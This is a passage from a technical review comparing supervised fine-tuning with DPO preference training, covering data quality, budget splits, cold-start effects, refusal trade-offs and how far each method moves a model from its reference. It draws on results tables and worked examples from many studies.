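| SFT | Best | – | 35.8 | 61.6 |
| Online DPO | Best | Model's own | 37.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO | Best | High | 33.6 | 62.0 |
| DPO | Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| DPO | Low | Worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the chosen answers matter more than the rejected ones. Replacing low-scoring chosen answers with the best ones added 10.7 points, while replacing high-scoring rejected answers with the worst ones added 2.9, even though the second replacement changed the reward model's scores more. The size of the score gap between chosen and rejected answers cannot explain this. Models trained with the best answers chosen and high-scoring ones rejected did much better than models trained with low-scoring answers chosen and the worst ones rejected, although the gap was smaller.

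The researchers confirmed this with a second set of pairs. When they raised the quality of both answers and kept the gap between them about the same, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by 7 to 9 points. When they kept the chosen answers and swapped in worse rejected ones, scores rose by only about 1 point.

The results were less one-sided on the five-benchmark average, where better chosen answers added 4.4 points and worse rejected answers added 2.3. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, with 4,603 prompts, the quality of the rejected answers made almost no difference.

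The same results also allow a direct comparison of SFT and DPO, although Pan and colleagues present the two in separate tables. When the best answers were used as chosen and the worst as rejected, DPO beat SFT on nine of the ten scores across the two datasets. SFT achieved almost three quarters of DPO's average gain on UltraFeedback and about a third on Open Assistant 2. When the rejected answers were nearly as good as the chosen ones, DPO's lead on UltraFeedback almost disappeared. This suggests that DPO's advantage over SFT comes from the rejected answers, even if the chosen answers account for most of the total improvement.

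### Why online DPO resembles SFT

Pan and colleagues predicted the similarity between SFT and their online DPO. They argued, much as Swamy and colleagues showed for SPIN, that lowering the probability of a model's own random samples has no effect on average. For the ordinary DPO loss, this holds only approximately. When margins are small, every pair has a weight close to one half, so the loss is nearly linear, which leaves SFT on the chosen answers plus a mild penalty for drift. The approximation gets worse as training widens the margins.

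This result applies only to unjudged answers from the current model, not to online training with a reward model or to rejected answers that researchers know to be worse.

If the chosen answers are weaker than the model's own, online DPO should make the model worse, just as SFT does. Geng and colleagues tested something close to this in their reversed control, where they used a smaller model's answers as the chosen ones and the larger model's own as the rejected ones. The score fell from 63.9 to 63.2.

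### Can both findings be right?

Pan and colleagues also derived a formula for where DPO ends up when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two sources:

DPO end point = ref(answer) × ( share among chosen / share among rejected )^(1/beta), rescaled to sum to one

They infer from it that a model is unlikely to produce answers much better than the chosen ones. In their example, beta is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model. The reference model then cancels out, and DPO gives exactly the same result as SFT.

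The same formula predicts delta learning when the rejected answers are weaker. Suppose a model gives a good answer 60% of the time, while 40% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones are good. SFT would lower the model to 40%. DPO would raise it to 80% at a beta of 1, and further at a lower beta. In this two-answer case, raising the share of good chosen answers from 40% to 60% has the same effect as lowering the share of good rejected answers from 20% to 10%. Either change would bring the model to 90%. Because the formula treats chosen and rejected answers symmetrically, it doesn't explain the experimental finding that chosen answers matter more.

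A quality threshold partly explains when the rejected answers help. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's performance after DPO rose with the average gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than Tülu, gave a smaller gain than the gap would suggest. Once the model that wrote them was about as good as Tülu, better chosen answers added little.

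Some of the low chosen answers in Pan and colleagues' data may fall below the quality threshold. On Open Assistant 2, for example, DPO with low answers chosen and worst answers rejected left the model slightly below its starting average. Most of the quality gaps between their chosen and rejected answers may also be past the point where a wider gap helps, which would make the rejected answers look unimportant. The two studies scored answers on different scales, so neither explanation is certain.

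The comparison hardest to reconcile with a plateau is at the top of the quality range. Replacing high-scoring chosen answers with the best ones, while keeping the same worst answers as the rejected ones, still raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 30.9 to 36.5. This contradicts a plateau if the high-scoring answers were already better than Tülu's own. Pan and colleagues give no score for Tülu's own answers, but running the same reward model on them would show whether that was the case.

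The plateau may also depend on the task. Lee and colleagues kept the rejected answers from s1-3B and took the chosen answers from increasingly capable models, up to one with 49 billion parameters. Scores hardly changed on mathematics, which the training data covered, but kept rising on science and coding. Improving the chosen answers also widened the quality gap between them and the rejected ones, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects, but it does show that scores can plateau on one kind of test while still rising on another.

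### Pairs drawn from the starting model

Many developers have neither stronger nor weaker models to write their answers, so they sample answers from the model they want to improve and score them. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and DPO on pairs of answers produced this way. In its task, which comes from cognitive therapy, the model must rewrite somebody's explanation of a bad event, such as "this failure proves I'm worthless", so that the cause seems less personal, permanent or far-reaching.

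They sampled several rewrites of each explanation and had a language model rate them on a five-point scale. The best became the chosen answer and the worst the rejected one, as long as their scores were at least half a point apart. They trained DeepSeek-R1-8B with SFT on the chosen rewrites and with DPO on the pairs. A separate model, Qwen 3.5-9B, rated the output on three qualities that the training was meant to improve, with 5 as the best score.

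| Quality | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to a healthier explanation | 4.15 | 4.23 | 4.65 |
| Absence of catastrophising | 3.90 | 4.02 | 4.22 |
| Constructive coping | 3.51 | 3.66 | 4.21 |

DPO's gains were roughly three to six times as large as SFT's. SFT also made the rewrites less coherent, a possible sign of drift.

This fits Gui and colleagues' finding that SFT on the best of eight samples improved the model only marginally. The model could already write the best sample, so training on it changes little. Using the worst sample as the rejected answer also trains the model against faults in its own output.

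The comparison probably overstates DPO's advantage, because Zhou and colleagues used identical training settings for both methods, and these may have suited DPO better. In the paper's other tests, the model ratings closely tracked human ratings, but the direct comparison of SFT with DPO used only Qwen as the judge.

### When the contrast teaches the wrong lesson

A pair does not tell the model which difference between the two answers made one better. If larger models use more bullet points than smaller ones, for example, a model can learn to add bullet points instead of learning to reason better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this is a particular problem when the same two models write every pair. They derived how well a single feature, such as bullet points, predicts which answer is the chosen one:

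accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × (difference in how often the two models use the feature)

If the model that writes the chosen answers uses bullet points in 80% of them, and the model that writes the rejected answers uses them in 30%, guessing the chosen answer from bullet points alone is right 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the new pairs have the same bias. When the answers come from many sources, the answer from the source that uses more bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the bias tends to shrink.

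Their results were much worse than those of Geng and colleagues. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on a dataset with many writers and a model judge, which raised its average on four tests by 4.80 points. When they rewrote the answers with one larger and one smaller model, the average change across several such pairs was −0.14 points. Six other models also gained less from a single pair of writers, and about half of them got worse. Using more writers, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most models.

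It isn't clear why the recipe worked for Tülu and OLMo-2-7B but not in Curci and colleagues' experiments. They mostly trained smaller or older models, used different models to write the answers, and selected their settings on separate tests. Their results limit the claim that any two models of different sizes will do, but they don't show whether SFT on the chosen answers would have done better, because they didn't run it.

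Training on these pairs can also make a model worse at particular tasks. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), a study of merging such signals, training the stronger Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers to those of its 3-billion-parameter version lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that take several steps to answer. Geng and colleagues found a loss of safety with their own best recipe, which prefers Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to those of the 1.5B model. The 3B model is easier to talk into unsafe answers, and after training on that pair, Tülu's score for resisting one family of such prompts fell from 87.7 to 62.3. The original Tülu 3 data also reduced it, to 68.7, so the choice of prompts probably accounts for much of the fall. But a larger model can be worse than a smaller one in some respects, and DPO can't exclude those from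 what it teaches.

### When SFT on the chosen answers wins

In theory, SFT should do best when the chosen answers are much better than the model's own. Lee and colleagues' results partly support this: SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, improved Nemotron, whereas SFT on the weaker answers had harmed it. DPO improved the model by similar amounts with either set of answers.

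SFT beat DPO more clearly in the 21 datasets of Geng and colleagues. DPO made Tülu worse when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B version wrote the rejected ones, while SFT on answers from the same 72B model improved it. During DPO, the probabilities of both answers fell. Even the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own, so the researchers suspect that DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour. A developer with access to a very strong model would therefore do better to use its answers for SFT than to pair them with others that are almost as good for DPO.

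Pairing the strong answers with much weaker ones may be better still. In the same experiments, DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model gained more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. But Tülu had already learned from answers by people and GPT-4o, so further SFT may have had less to add. A less trained model might gain more from SFT.

In Pan and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, SFT on the best answers scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of DPO with rejected answers of high, medium or low quality (33.6 to 34.5). Only DPO with the worst rejected answers did better, by 0.7 points. SFT on good answers was thus about as effective as DPO for open-ended conversation, and DPO's lead came mainly from the other benchmarks.

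SFT may also be the better choice when the starting checkpoint is poor or the labels are unreliable. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) compared the methods on OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, and found that DPO alone did not beat SFT. The starting model often gave empty or irrelevant answers, and in many pairs the two answers seemed equally harmful. A model learns little from such pairs through DPO, while SFT at least gives it examples of complete answers. Applying DPO after SFT did help.

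SFT may also suit tasks with one right answer better than DPO does. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) notes that SFT pushes all the probability onto the chosen answer, while DPO can leave most of it on answers outside the pair. If the chosen answer is a working program, SFT's target makes more sense.

### What identical pairs leave open

Even when the rejected answers clearly help, this design cannot show that the labels are the reason without controls like the reversed and equal pairs of Geng and colleagues. Lee and colleagues showed why this matters when they trained Nemotron on four kinds of pairs from one model. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its mathematics score from 71.1 to 73.0, but every other combination also raised it to at least 71.9, including the one that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones. Most of the gain must have come from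 something other than which solution was correct. The researchers credit the quality of the reasoning, but chance or the extra training could also explain part of such small differences.

The design also limits SFT to answers selected for preference pairs, which need a clear difference between the two answers. SFT examples only need to be excellent, so someone planning to use SFT alone would not have chosen answers from a 3B model to train Tülu.

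## Splitting a fixed data budget, and adding a preference stage after SFT

Developers usually have to divide their money between example answers and comparisons before they have a dataset, and later decide whether to add a preference stage to an SFT model. Raghavendra and colleagues studied the first decision, and four studies from 2026 are relevant to the second.

### Dividing a fixed number of examples

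Raghavendra and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. SFT examples made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each fixed data budget. Models that got both SFT and preference data went through SFT, then DPO.

| Task | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Reddit users' own summaries | Human comparisons from 2020 | Win rate over users' summaries, GPT-4o as judge |
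| Helpful conversation | Best-rated answer to each prompt | Best- and worst-rated answers to each prompt | Win rate over reference answers, GPT-4o as judge |
| Instruction following | Tülu 3 examples | Tülu 3 pairs | IFEval |
| School mathematics | Solutions by GPT-4o | Solutions by a fine-tuned Llama, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on the GSM8k test |

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, results improved as the share of preference pairs rose, as long as some SFT data remained. The pattern was similar with KTO, a preference method that learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad.

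On the three tasks other than instruction following, training on 5,000 examples with 25% for SFT (1,250 SFT examples and 3,750 preference pairs) did about as well as training on 20,000 with 75% for SFT (15,000 SFT examples and 5,000 preference pairs). The larger budget had more of both, but nearly all of the extra data was for SFT, so the benefit of more SFT examples must have levelled off early on these tasks.

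The training settings may explain part of SFT's lead at small budgets. With 16 examples per update and two epochs, 100 examples give only about 13 updates, and DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's. DPO may have done badly on 100 pairs because it hardly changed the model. Tuning the learning rate separately for each budget would show how much of the lead remains.

The comparison between the two kinds of data is also fairer on some tasks than on others. For helpful conversation, both kinds came from the same pool of rated answers, so a pair was an SFT example plus the worst-rated answer to the same prompt. For Reddit summaries, the SFT examples were again written by the users themselves, so the gap left by the 2020 study remains.

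### The cold-start problem

When the researchers ran DPO directly on the pretrained Llamas, without SFT first, the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters improved little or not at all on any task. With enough preference pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model got better at summaries and instruction following, but improved only modestly at mathematics. SFT improved all three models steadily.

Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT fixed most of the problem, raising results on tests such as GSM8k by 15 to 20% over DPO alone. Even the best split improved mathematics results only modestly over SFT alone.

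Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem and attribute it to the distance between the pretrained model's usual answers and the answers in the data. The DPO loss suggests a further reason, which is the third step below:

1. The pretrained model often answers a mathematics problem with a single word or phrase, even when the prompt asks for numbered steps.
2. The answers in the preference pairs mostly use numbered steps, because the model that wrote them had already learned to do so.
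3. The effects of a DPO update on anything the chosen and rejected answers share largely cancel, so the model gets little push towards writing in steps.
4. The reference model is the pretrained model, which rarely writes in steps, so the tie to it also discourages them.
5. The model may learn which worked solutions are better, but it still seldom writes a proper one.
6. SFT raises the probability of the whole example answer, including its format. Once the model writes in steps, DPO can improve what the steps contain.

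An example with invented numbers shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a model gives worked solutions 5% of the time and one-word answers otherwise, and gets 40% of the worked solutions and 20% of the one-word answers right. Its overall accuracy is 21%. If DPO raises the accuracy of worked solutions to 60% without making them more common, overall accuracy rises only to 22%. If SFT first makes 95% of answers worked solutions, overall accuracy rises to 39%, and the same improvement from DPO then raises it to 58%.

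DPO alone changed the real model's format somewhat. The researchers read 50 of its GSM8k answers and found more attempts at step-by-step reasoning, but few used the required format and many rambled. The answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 289 before training and 457 in the training data. When the model was trained on 1,000 SFT examples and then 9,000 preference pairs, the average was 446.

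One problem in the paper is to find the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. The heels cost $33 and $66, so the answer is $104.

- The pretrained model answered $200 with no working.
- After DPO alone, the model wrote numbered lines that repeated the same false statement and never reached an answer.
- After SFT alone, it set out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 and got $94.
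- After SFT and then DPO, it got $104.

Lowering beta helped only slightly on mathematics, so the tie to the reference model is probably not the main obstacle.

However, the method used to make the mathematics pairs exaggerates the problem. A Llama 3.1 8B model that had already had SFT on 1,000 solutions wrote all the answers. When the same pretrained model gets 1,000 SFT examples before DPO, it becomes almost identical to the model that wrote the pairs, which is when DPO works best. DPO alone starts from the pretrained model, which is much less similar to the one that wrote the pairs. Its budget also leaves out the 1,000 SFT examples used to produce them. Pairs sampled from the pretrained model itself would test more fairly whether DPO needs SFT first.

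### When examples and comparisons differ in price

The comparisons so far count one SFT example the same as one preference pair, but the two can differ in cost. Raghavendra and colleagues spent about twice as much on having GPT-4o write a mathematics solution as on having it judge a pair. For human labour, they put the cost of a written answer at one to two times that of a comparison, but the $0.67 they cite for a comparison implies a ratio of 0.75 to 1.5.

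The table shows what $10 buys at four of the price ratios they simulated, if the cheaper item costs $0.001.

| Price of an SFT example to a pair | All spent on SFT | $1 on SFT and $9 on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1,000 examples | 100 examples, 9,000 pairs |
| 2 to 1 | 5,000 examples | 500 examples, 9,000 pairs |
| 1 to 1 | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, 9,000 pairs |
| 1 to 5 | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, 1,800 pairs |

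For mathematics and instruction following, the best split at most prices was some initial SFT, with most of the money spent on preference pairs. SFT alone was better only when the budget was small or when an SFT example cost much less than a preference pair. The price difference matters because a developer who buys pairs at the price in the last row gets less than a third as much data.

Examples can be that cheap when good answers already exist, as in textbooks with worked solutions, and comparisons can be expensive when an expert has to read two long answers closely. The simulation also treats prompts as free.

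### More reliable answers, few newly solved problems

Developers who already have an SFT model only need to decide whether to add a preference stage. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen models to solve reasoning problems using Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A larger model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, first attempted about 3,000 problems several times each. SFT used the 10,785 attempts that reached the right answer and supported it with a meaningful Z3 check. DPO started from the last SFT checkpoint and used 3,459 pairs, each contrasting one such attempt with another that was wrong, unfinished, or correct but poorly supported.

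Each model then attempted 7,254 test problems four times. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | At least once: start | SFT | SFT + DPO | All four times: start | SFT | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 97.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 64.1 | 89.2 | 91.7 |
| 9B | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 85.8 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| 27B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 98.6 |

SFT produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models. DPO raised the share of problems solved all four times by 1.1 to 2.5 points, but led to hardly any newly solved problems. After DPO, the 4B model solved 25 problems that it had never solved after SFT, and failed on 8 that it had solved before.

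This test can show few newly solved problems, though, because many of the problems are multiple choice. In four attempts, random guessing has a 68% chance of answering a four-option question correctly at least once, and a 94% chance for a yes-or-no question. The result is therefore weak evidence that DPO cannot teach a model to solve new kinds of problems.

Ganguly and colleagues also ran a control that most such studies leave out. They trained another copy of the 4B SFT model with more SFT instead of DPO, using the same amount of compute, and tested it on 1,000 problems from five harder benchmarks.

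| Training | Attempts correct | Solved at least once | Solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |

More SFT improved reliability as much as DPO did, so the gain did not require rejected answers. DPO scored 1.2 and 1.8 points higher on the other two measures, but with 1,000 problems those differences could be due to chance. Further SFT helped even though the SFT loss had levelled off before DPO began, so a flat loss is not reliable evidence that more SFT won't help.

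The choice of SFT data mattered far more than the choice of second stage. After SFT on the final answers without the reasoning and Z3 checks, the model solved only 12.6% of these problems on all four attempts.

The contrast may have helped more with the quality of the checks. The share of attempts that were both correct and backed by a meaningful Z3 check was 3.6 to 5.0 points higher with DPO than with the SFT models. This makes sense because some rejected attempts had correct answers with weak support. The comparison with extra SFT covers only accuracy and reliability, so it doesn't show whether more SFT would have improved the checks too.

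### Adding experts' comparisons to a large training mix

For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* by Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), seven scholars spent about a year writing and comparing answers to questions that touch on Islamic ethics, theology and law, producing 2,782 SFT examples and 5,386 preference pairs. The researchers added these to an existing training recipe for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, with SFT on nearly 3 million examples followed by DPO on about 195,000 pairs. The names of the models in the paper are misleading.

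- **Baseline:** the existing recipe, without the scholars' data.
- **SFT-Only:** the scholars' examples added to the SFT stage, with the same DPO stage as the baseline.
- **SFT+DPO:** the scholars' examples and pairs added to their respective stages.

All three models were therefore trained with DPO. Comparing the last two shows the effect of adding a few thousand specialised pairs to a much larger preference stage, rather than the effect of adding DPO to SFT.

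Three senior scholars judged the answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred SFT-Only to the baseline in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. In the rest, the two answers tied or both failed. Adding the pairs made much less difference. The scholars preferred SFT+DPO in 28.0% of judgements and SFT-Only in 20.9%. This difference was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.166) or on any one team's prompts.

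| Source of the prompts | SFT-Only preferred | SFT+DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 30.0% | 30.7% |
| Team 2 | 19.3% | 26.7% |
| Team 3 | 13.3% | 26.7% |

This is not good evidence that the pairs had no effect. The judges agreed barely more than chance on this comparison. The significance test used the majority verdict on each prompt, but a quarter of the prompts had none. Ties and double failures left even fewer usable prompts, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

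The pairs also added little new data beyond the answers the scholars had rejected. In 91% of the pairs, a scholar had written or edited the preferred answer, and most of these answers were probably already in the SFT data. Sencar and colleagues had collected the rejected answers while looking for prompts that existing models handled badly, so the pairs took little extra work to create, and even a small benefit might justify using them.

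### Opposite effects on refusals

An added stage can also improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five instruction-tuned models to refuse harmful requests in Arabic while still answering harmless ones. Within 30 updates of SFT on refusals alone, all five models were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts. Adding helpful answers to the training data solved this, and the researchers chose the best mixture for each model.

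They then ran DPO from these SFT models with 20,000 pairs. In half of the pairs, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was a harmful answer. In the other half, the preferred response was a helpful answer and the rejected one was a needless refusal. Ideally, refusals would rise on harmful prompts and fall on harmless ones. The table gives refusal rates on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts.

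| Model | Harmful: SFT | Harmful: SFT + DPO | Harmless: SFT | Harmless: SFT + DPO | Odds ratio: SFT | Odds ratio: SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 92.3% | 88.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% | 61 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92.8% | 86.1% | 22.6% | 17.9% | 44 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.4% | 89.5% | 18.6% | 13.7% | 53 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.8% | 96.2% | 22.0% | 31.3% | 46 | 56 |

None of the four models improved in both respects. Three refused less often on both kinds of prompt, and Llama refused more often on both. The fifth model, Fanar, is not in the table because the researchers estimated its result from the others instead of measuring it.

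The odds ratio, calculated here from the refusal rates, measures how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is the odds of refusing a harmful prompt divided by the odds of refusing a harmless one, so higher is better. After DPO, it fell clearly for ALLaM and the smaller Qwen and stayed the same for the larger Qwen. It rose for Llama, but by so little that the rise could be chance. DPO therefore mostly changed how often the models refused overall, even though the preference pairs contained both kinds of example.

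These are single training runs, and at least one setup was unstable. With an earlier version of the pairs, one Llama run produced a model that refused 29% of harmless prompts, and another produced one that refused 75%. The two runs differed in the order of the data file, but the software reshuffled the data, so the order may not be the cause. The test also counts only refusals, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless.

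### How much SFT to do first

In their work on security flaws in code, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with SFT for up to five epochs and started DPO from different checkpoints along the way. They built the preference data by sampling eight answers to each question from the SFT model and pairing correct ones with incorrect ones. The test set had 1,970 pieces of code, half with a known flaw and half with the same flaw repaired. To score, a model had to find the flaw in the first version and recognise that it was gone from the second.

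DPO scored 34.9% higher, in relative terms, when it started after five epochs of SFT than after one, while ORPO scored only 14.5% higher. ORPO did better than DPO from the one-epoch checkpoint but worse from the five-epoch one, probably because ORPO's loss includes an SFT term, which can make up for some of the missing SFT during the preference stage.

The SFT model also improved over those epochs, so the higher final score doesn't mean DPO added more. Training the SFT model for longer may also change the preference pairs, because a question yields a pair only if the model answers it correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once.

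The advice to do more SFT first doesn't apply to every kind of second stage. Li and colleagues found that too much SFT limited the gains from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes groups of new answers during training and learns from the differences in score within each group. Heavy SFT makes a model's answers more alike, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score.

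### Why an added stage cannot rank the losses

| Study | Where DPO started | Same model with extra SFT instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguly and colleagues | Last SFT checkpoint | Yes, for the 4B model |
| Sencar and colleagues | SFT models, with DPO in every version | No |
| Zbib and colleagues | Selected SFT version of each model | No |
| Li and colleagues | SFT checkpoints from one to five epochs | No |

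These studies show whether a pipeline benefits from the extra stage, but using them to compare how much each stage contributed can be misleading. In Ganguly and colleagues' 4B model, SFT raised the share of problems solved all four times by 25.1 points and DPO raised it by 2.5, which makes SFT look ten times as effective.

But SFT went first, when the model still failed this test on 35.9% of problems. By the time DPO started, the model failed on only 10.8%, probably the harder ones. SFT removed 70% of the failures it started with and DPO removed 23%, so the difference between them is much smaller when measured this way. Reversing the order would change both figures, and the cold-start results suggest that on some tasks DPO would do far worse if it went first.

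The fixed-budget experiments can help decide what data to buy, but they cannot show which loss is better either. The best results on large budgets came from using both losses, and the runs that used only one differed in their data as well as their loss.

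## How far each method moves the model from its starting point

The studies of budgets and added stages measured what a model gained, but not how far it moved from its starting point. A model that has moved a long way may have lost abilities that nobody tested. Which method moves the model less depends on who wrote the training answers, how the researchers set the learning rate and what they measured.

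SFT moves a model towards whatever produced the chosen answers, which may be close to the starting model or very far from it. DPO has no such target, and its drift depends more on beta, the learning rate and the length of training.

### Reward against drift on film reviews

Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 film-review experiment is the cleanest test because a sentiment classifier supplies the true reward. The model must write a positive continuation of a review's opening, and every method starts from the same fine-tuned GPT-2-large, which is also the reference model.

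A graph plots each saved checkpoint's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. A method's frontier is the highest reward it reaches at each level of divergence. A method with a higher frontier gets more reward for the same divergence. The researchers deliberately varied the settings to cover a wide range of divergences, so the graph doesn't show how far each method moves the model in ordinary use.

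Across the 22 runs, DPO had the highest reward at every distance from the starting model. It beat PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model. DPO and PPO have the same objective, so the gap in reward reflects how well each optimises it.

SFT on the chosen continuations covers only a small part of the graph because its runs differed only in their random seed. More seeds would probably not have widened that range. The reference model wrote both continuations in each pair and the classifier always picked the more positive one, so SFT's ideal end point is the same as best-of-two sampling, at a drift of 0.193. PPO's lowest drift target was 3, about 15 times as high. Because the classifier's preferences are always consistent, DPO has no finite end point here. It keeps moving the model for as long as training lasts, and a lower beta moves it further.

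In practice, SFT can move the model further than 0.193 if the model starts to memorise particular continuations. This extra movement adds little reward, which may be why DPO did better even at low drift, where the two methods should nearly tie in theory.

SFT could cover more of the graph if researchers selected samples more strictly. If they keep the best of n samples, the ideal drift is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for the best of 8. Reaching PPO's lowest target would take the best of 54. A series of SFT runs with increasing n would have produced a proper frontier for SFT to compare with DPO's.

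### Why chosen answers become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answers along with the rejected ones. This looks like a failure, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that some fall is normal when the reference model has already had SFT on the same chosen answers:

1. After SFT, the reference model produces roughly the same mix of answers as the chosen set.
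2. The average of D(chosen), the change in log-probability since the reference model, is then roughly an average over the reference model's own answers.
3. That average equals −KL(reference ‖ trained).
4. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average starts at zero and falls whichever way the model moves.

The example with two answers shows how the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall while a model improves. A beats B 80% of the time, and after SFT the model gives A 65% of the time, the same share as in the chosen answers. DPO with a beta of 1 then raises that to 88%. The log-probability of A rises by 0.30 and that of B falls by 1.08. Because B makes up 35% of the chosen answers, their average log-probability changes by 0.65 × 0.30 − 0.35 × 1.08 = −0.18.

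Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries. Win rates rose at first as the models assigned lower probability to the chosen summaries, and fell only after that probability had dropped further.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) dispute the first step in *The Importance of Online Data*. They consider it more realistic to assume that the reference model resembles the source of both answers in each pair, not just the chosen ones. However, the fall in the chosen answers' probability doesn't depend on that step. If DPO starts from the original 50% A, their average log-probability rises by 0.05 at a beta of 2, barely changes at 1, and falls by 0.34 at 0.5. The chosen answers are most likely at SFT's end point, so a method that goes far enough past it must make them less likely.

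Another explanation, from Song, Swamy and colleagues, is that the model generalises to better answers outside the data. In their example, the model gives three answers equal probability and represents the second as exactly halfway between the other two. Suppose the first is the best and the third the worst, but the training pairs compare only the second with the third. Raising the second relative to the third also raises the first relative to the second. When the second answer is 2.7 times as likely as the third, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The second answer has become less likely even though the data favoured it, while the probability of the best answer, which never appeared in the data, has doubled. The model that learned to prefer three bold headings to two and then produced 81 had generalised in the same way, with a much worse result.

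### When the fall does harm

Preference optimisation can lower the probability of the preferred answers, an effect that *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. The paper reports cases in which probability moved from the preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning. This happened when the researchers trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, and the shift made the model less safe.

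The risk is greatest when the chosen and rejected answers are similar. Suppose both answers refuse a request and differ only in wording. DPO has to make one more likely relative to the other, although the model represents them in almost the same way. This may raise the probability of a third answer, such as agreeing to help, more than that of either refusal. The paper derives a score for each pair from the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two answers. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the loss of safety.

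Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a toy task, choosing one of three actions at each step, with only one preference pair as data. After SFT on the preferred sequence, they applied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. Even in this simple setting, all three methods made both sequences in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside it.

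A fall in the chosen answers' log-probability is therefore a poor warning sign, because it can happen whether the model is getting better or worse. Developers can tell which only by sampling answers from the trained model and checking which answers became more likely. SFT avoids this problem because any such fall raises its loss.

### Why DPO controls drift only loosely

DPO does not necessarily keep the trained model close to the reference model, even though its derivation starts from an objective that penalises KL(trained ‖ reference). That divergence is an average over answers the trained model writes, but DPO never samples such answers, and its loss compares the two models only on the answers in the dataset.

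Suppose the reference model gives A and B about 50% each, and gives a nonsense answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰. At a beta of 1, DPO should end at 80% A and 20% B, with a drift of 0.19. If 1% of the probability then moves to the nonsense answer, A falls to 79.2% and B to 19.8%. A is still four times as likely as B, so the DPO loss is the same, but the drift triples to about 0.60. If the reference model gave the nonsense answer zero probability, the drift would be infinite.

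Song, Swamy and colleagues proved that this can happen even if the rewards implied by DPO are almost perfect on answers the reference model writes. DPO's guarantee requires the reference model to give a reasonable probability to every answer a trained model might produce. RLHF requires this only for models within a limited distance of the reference, because it measures the penalty on new samples. If every reward is between -R and R, RLHF's drift cannot exceed 2R / beta. With R at 1 and beta at 0.1, the limit is 20, which still allows a lot of drift.

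The researchers then added the missing penalty to DPO in a method called HyPO. It samples new answers during training and uses them only to estimate the KL divergence, so it needs no reward model or extra labels. They compared HyPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, starting from Pythia models fine-tuned on human-written summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are averages over three seeds.

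| Model | Method | Win rate | Drift from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

A drift of 69 is very large for summaries of at most 53 tokens. It means a typical summary from the trained model is about 10³⁰ times as likely under that model as under the reference model. HyPO drifted less and had a higher win rate, so at least some of DPO's drift did not improve its summaries.

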